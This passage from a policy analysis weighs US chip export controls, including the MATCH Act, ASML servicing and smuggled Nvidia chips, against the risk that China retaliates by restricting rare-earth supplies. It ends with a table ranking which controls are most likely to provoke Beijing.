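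China's state media have since highlighted Europe's objections to the MATCH Act. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reported that Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the act "extremely unwise". His foreign minister had made a similar complaint on a visit to Beijing a week earlier. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Several ministers raised the issue with Greer, who joined by video.

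These governments have commercial reasons to object. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, and two of its main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. The sponsors have already softened the bill, which would now require ASML and other foreign companies to get US permission before servicing restricted machines in China. An earlier draft banned such servicing. Beijing may hope that allied pressure will weaken the bill further, and it has little reason to retaliate before it knows the final terms.

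If Trump signs the package in late December, the truce will expire about two weeks later, and the 150 days for allies would run until late May 2027. China would have to decide whether to renew its suspensions knowing that the law was coming but before feeling its effects.

### The case for holding back

The argument for restraint is that a chip restriction imposed now could do more immediate damage to American industry than to China's. China can stop some factories within weeks, while new refineries and magnet plants take years to build. The same restriction would be safer once the United States had its own stockpiles and suppliers.

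Few officials make this case openly, probably because it means admitting that China can influence US security policy. Bessent came closest when he told reporters that the administration's objective was "to de-risk, not to decouple", which means reducing dependence on China while continuing to trade with it. His support for listing Megaspeed makes him a more persuasive advocate than Lutnick, because it is hard to accuse him of opposing all controls.

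The results have been disappointing for a policy meant to secure supplies. IANS cites a CSIS analysis of US imports from China of the rare-earth compounds and metals that China restricted in April 2025. These imports averaged 76.8 tonnes a month before the controls and 19.3 tonnes a month under the truce, between November 2025 and September 2026, a fall of about 75%.

Supplies of magnets were better, with China still selling hundreds of tonnes a month to American buyers. US restraint probably helped prevent a general cut-off like the one that closed factories in 2025, but it did not restore normal supply. Washington cannot easily tell how much worse deliveries would have been if it had been less cautious.

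The argument for holding back also has no clear end date. China will probably control the supply of magnet materials well into the 2030s, and chipmakers will have released several more generations of AI chips by then. Advocates of holding back would need to say how much supply would be enough for the US to stop doing so. A year's stockpile would be a more realistic target than full independence, though China could obstruct stockpiling too.

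According to The Business Times, Ryan Hass, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution who advised President Obama, told The New York Times that China wants to prolong "this fragile stability for as long as they can". China would use that time to improve its own chips, so a delay helps Washington only if the United States builds mineral capacity faster than China builds chip capacity.

### The case against holding back

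Critics argue that concessions encourage Beijing to use minerals as leverage again, and that they also cause the United States to lose its lead in computing power.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, makes the strongest case that the Busan deal set a dangerous precedent and that a freeze on new controls favours China. During Xi's September visit, Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, called Trump "the very first president who has negotiated away our export controls", according to Roll Call. The White House replied that the administration had created the most rigorous export-control regime in modern history, a claim that is hard to reconcile with a year without additions to the Entity List.

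Some evidence supports the claim about coercion. China kept limiting rare-earth supplies after Washington suspended the affiliates rule, and it now treats the truce as covering more than Washington appears to have promised.

But China has not acted as though every threat will work. It has not publicly made mineral supplies conditional on the repeal of older chip restrictions. In November it threatened countermeasures, but when the United States put the rule into effect anyway, China renewed its suspension of the minerals ban. If China had expected the United States to yield again, it would probably have pressed harder.

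The claim about computing power is stronger, but the H200 is a poor example because so few have reached China. Estimates by SemiAnalysis and the Institute for Progress suggest that smuggled and rented chips matter much more. Huang acknowledged at the December hearing that smugglers are bringing in computers containing Nvidia chips.

Some of this would have happened whatever Washington did, and many of the smuggled chips probably reached China before the truce. Still, a year's delay in acting against suspected smugglers gave Chinese companies more useful computing power than the licences did. Reluctance to enforce existing rules may therefore have harmed the United States more than any other form of restraint, and it is also the form that the threat of retaliation justifies least.

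### American leverage over China

The United States can threaten China's supplies too, as it did in spring 2025. After China slowed rare-earth licences that May, Washington restricted exports of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and chemicals including ethane, a gas used to make plastics. China had few other places to buy these products. American companies dominate the market for advanced chip-design software, China's new C919 airliner uses engines partly made in the United States, and almost all of China's imported ethane was American.

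The US restrictions helped bring China back to negotiations. After talks in June, China restored some rare-earth supplies, and Washington then lifted the restrictions. That was useful, but it mostly recovered what American officials thought they had already won in Geneva the month before. China also learned that Washington would trade away export controls.

American leverage seems better at ending a shortage than at preventing the next one. Four months after the episode, China announced its largest package of mineral controls. Trump threatened controls on "critical software" and an additional 100% tariff, but he never imposed the tariff, and Washington had to suspend the affiliates rule to get China to suspend its new controls.

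US export controls also hurt American companies. A software company loses Chinese customers during a ban and may not win them all back, while ethane producers must find other buyers for a product that few foreign ports can handle. China has the same problem with its own controls, because each cut-off encourages customers to invest in alternatives. But China can often slow a licence without announcing anything, while American companies usually have to tell investors when Washington stops their sales.

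The MATCH Act could add to this leverage because chipmaking machines need regular servicing. If ASML needed US permission to service machines in China, Washington could approve more of that work when China exported minerals freely and less when it did not. But Washington would need Dutch cooperation to do this reliably, and the bill has angered the Dutch government. Advanced AI chips are less useful as leverage because Chinese customs officers already turn them away, so a threat to withhold them has little force.

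### Which controls are most likely to provoke China

China's past responses suggest a rough order of risk:

| Kind of control | Recent example | China's response | Likely risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement against particular companies | Letters stopping some machine sales to Hua Hong, April 2026 | None clearly tied to it | Low for a single company, higher for a long public list |
| Closing loopholes | Affiliates rule, September 2025 | Rare-earth and other mineral controls | High if broad and sudden |
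| Closing loopholes | Remote-access rule, November 2026 | A threat, but no reported countermeasure by 25 November | Moderate while Beijing watches how officials apply it |
| Bans on finished chips | Limits on Nvidia's H20, April 2025 | None separable from the tariff dispute | Low while China discourages imports |
| Limits on chipmaking machines | Wider rules on chips and machines, December 2024 | A ban on mineral exports the next day | High |

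The Hua Hong letters also limited machine sales, but they went to a few American suppliers. A law that names China and applies to Dutch and Japanese companies would be much harder for Beijing to ignore, so how a restriction is imposed can matter as much as what it restricts.

Stricter enforcement of existing controls is probably the safest way for Washington to take a harder line. Adding one smuggling network to the Entity List puts no new limit on what Chinese companies may legally buy, and Beijing has mostly tolerated the existing limits. The hundred or so delayed listings are riskier because they include some of China's best-known technology companies. Publishing them in small groups might lower the risk, but each announcement would give Beijing another occasion to respond.

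The bills in Congress carry very different risks of retaliation, though they are likely to arrive together. Chip tracking would mostly help enforce existing rules, and a ban on Blackwell sales would withhold a product that China does not expect to receive. The MATCH Act threatens the machines that Chinese factories need to replace American chips, and Beijing has attacked it repeatedly since May. If China retaliates against the defence bill, the MATCH Act is the most likely reason. The 150-day delay gives both governments time to bargain over how Washington applies the act.
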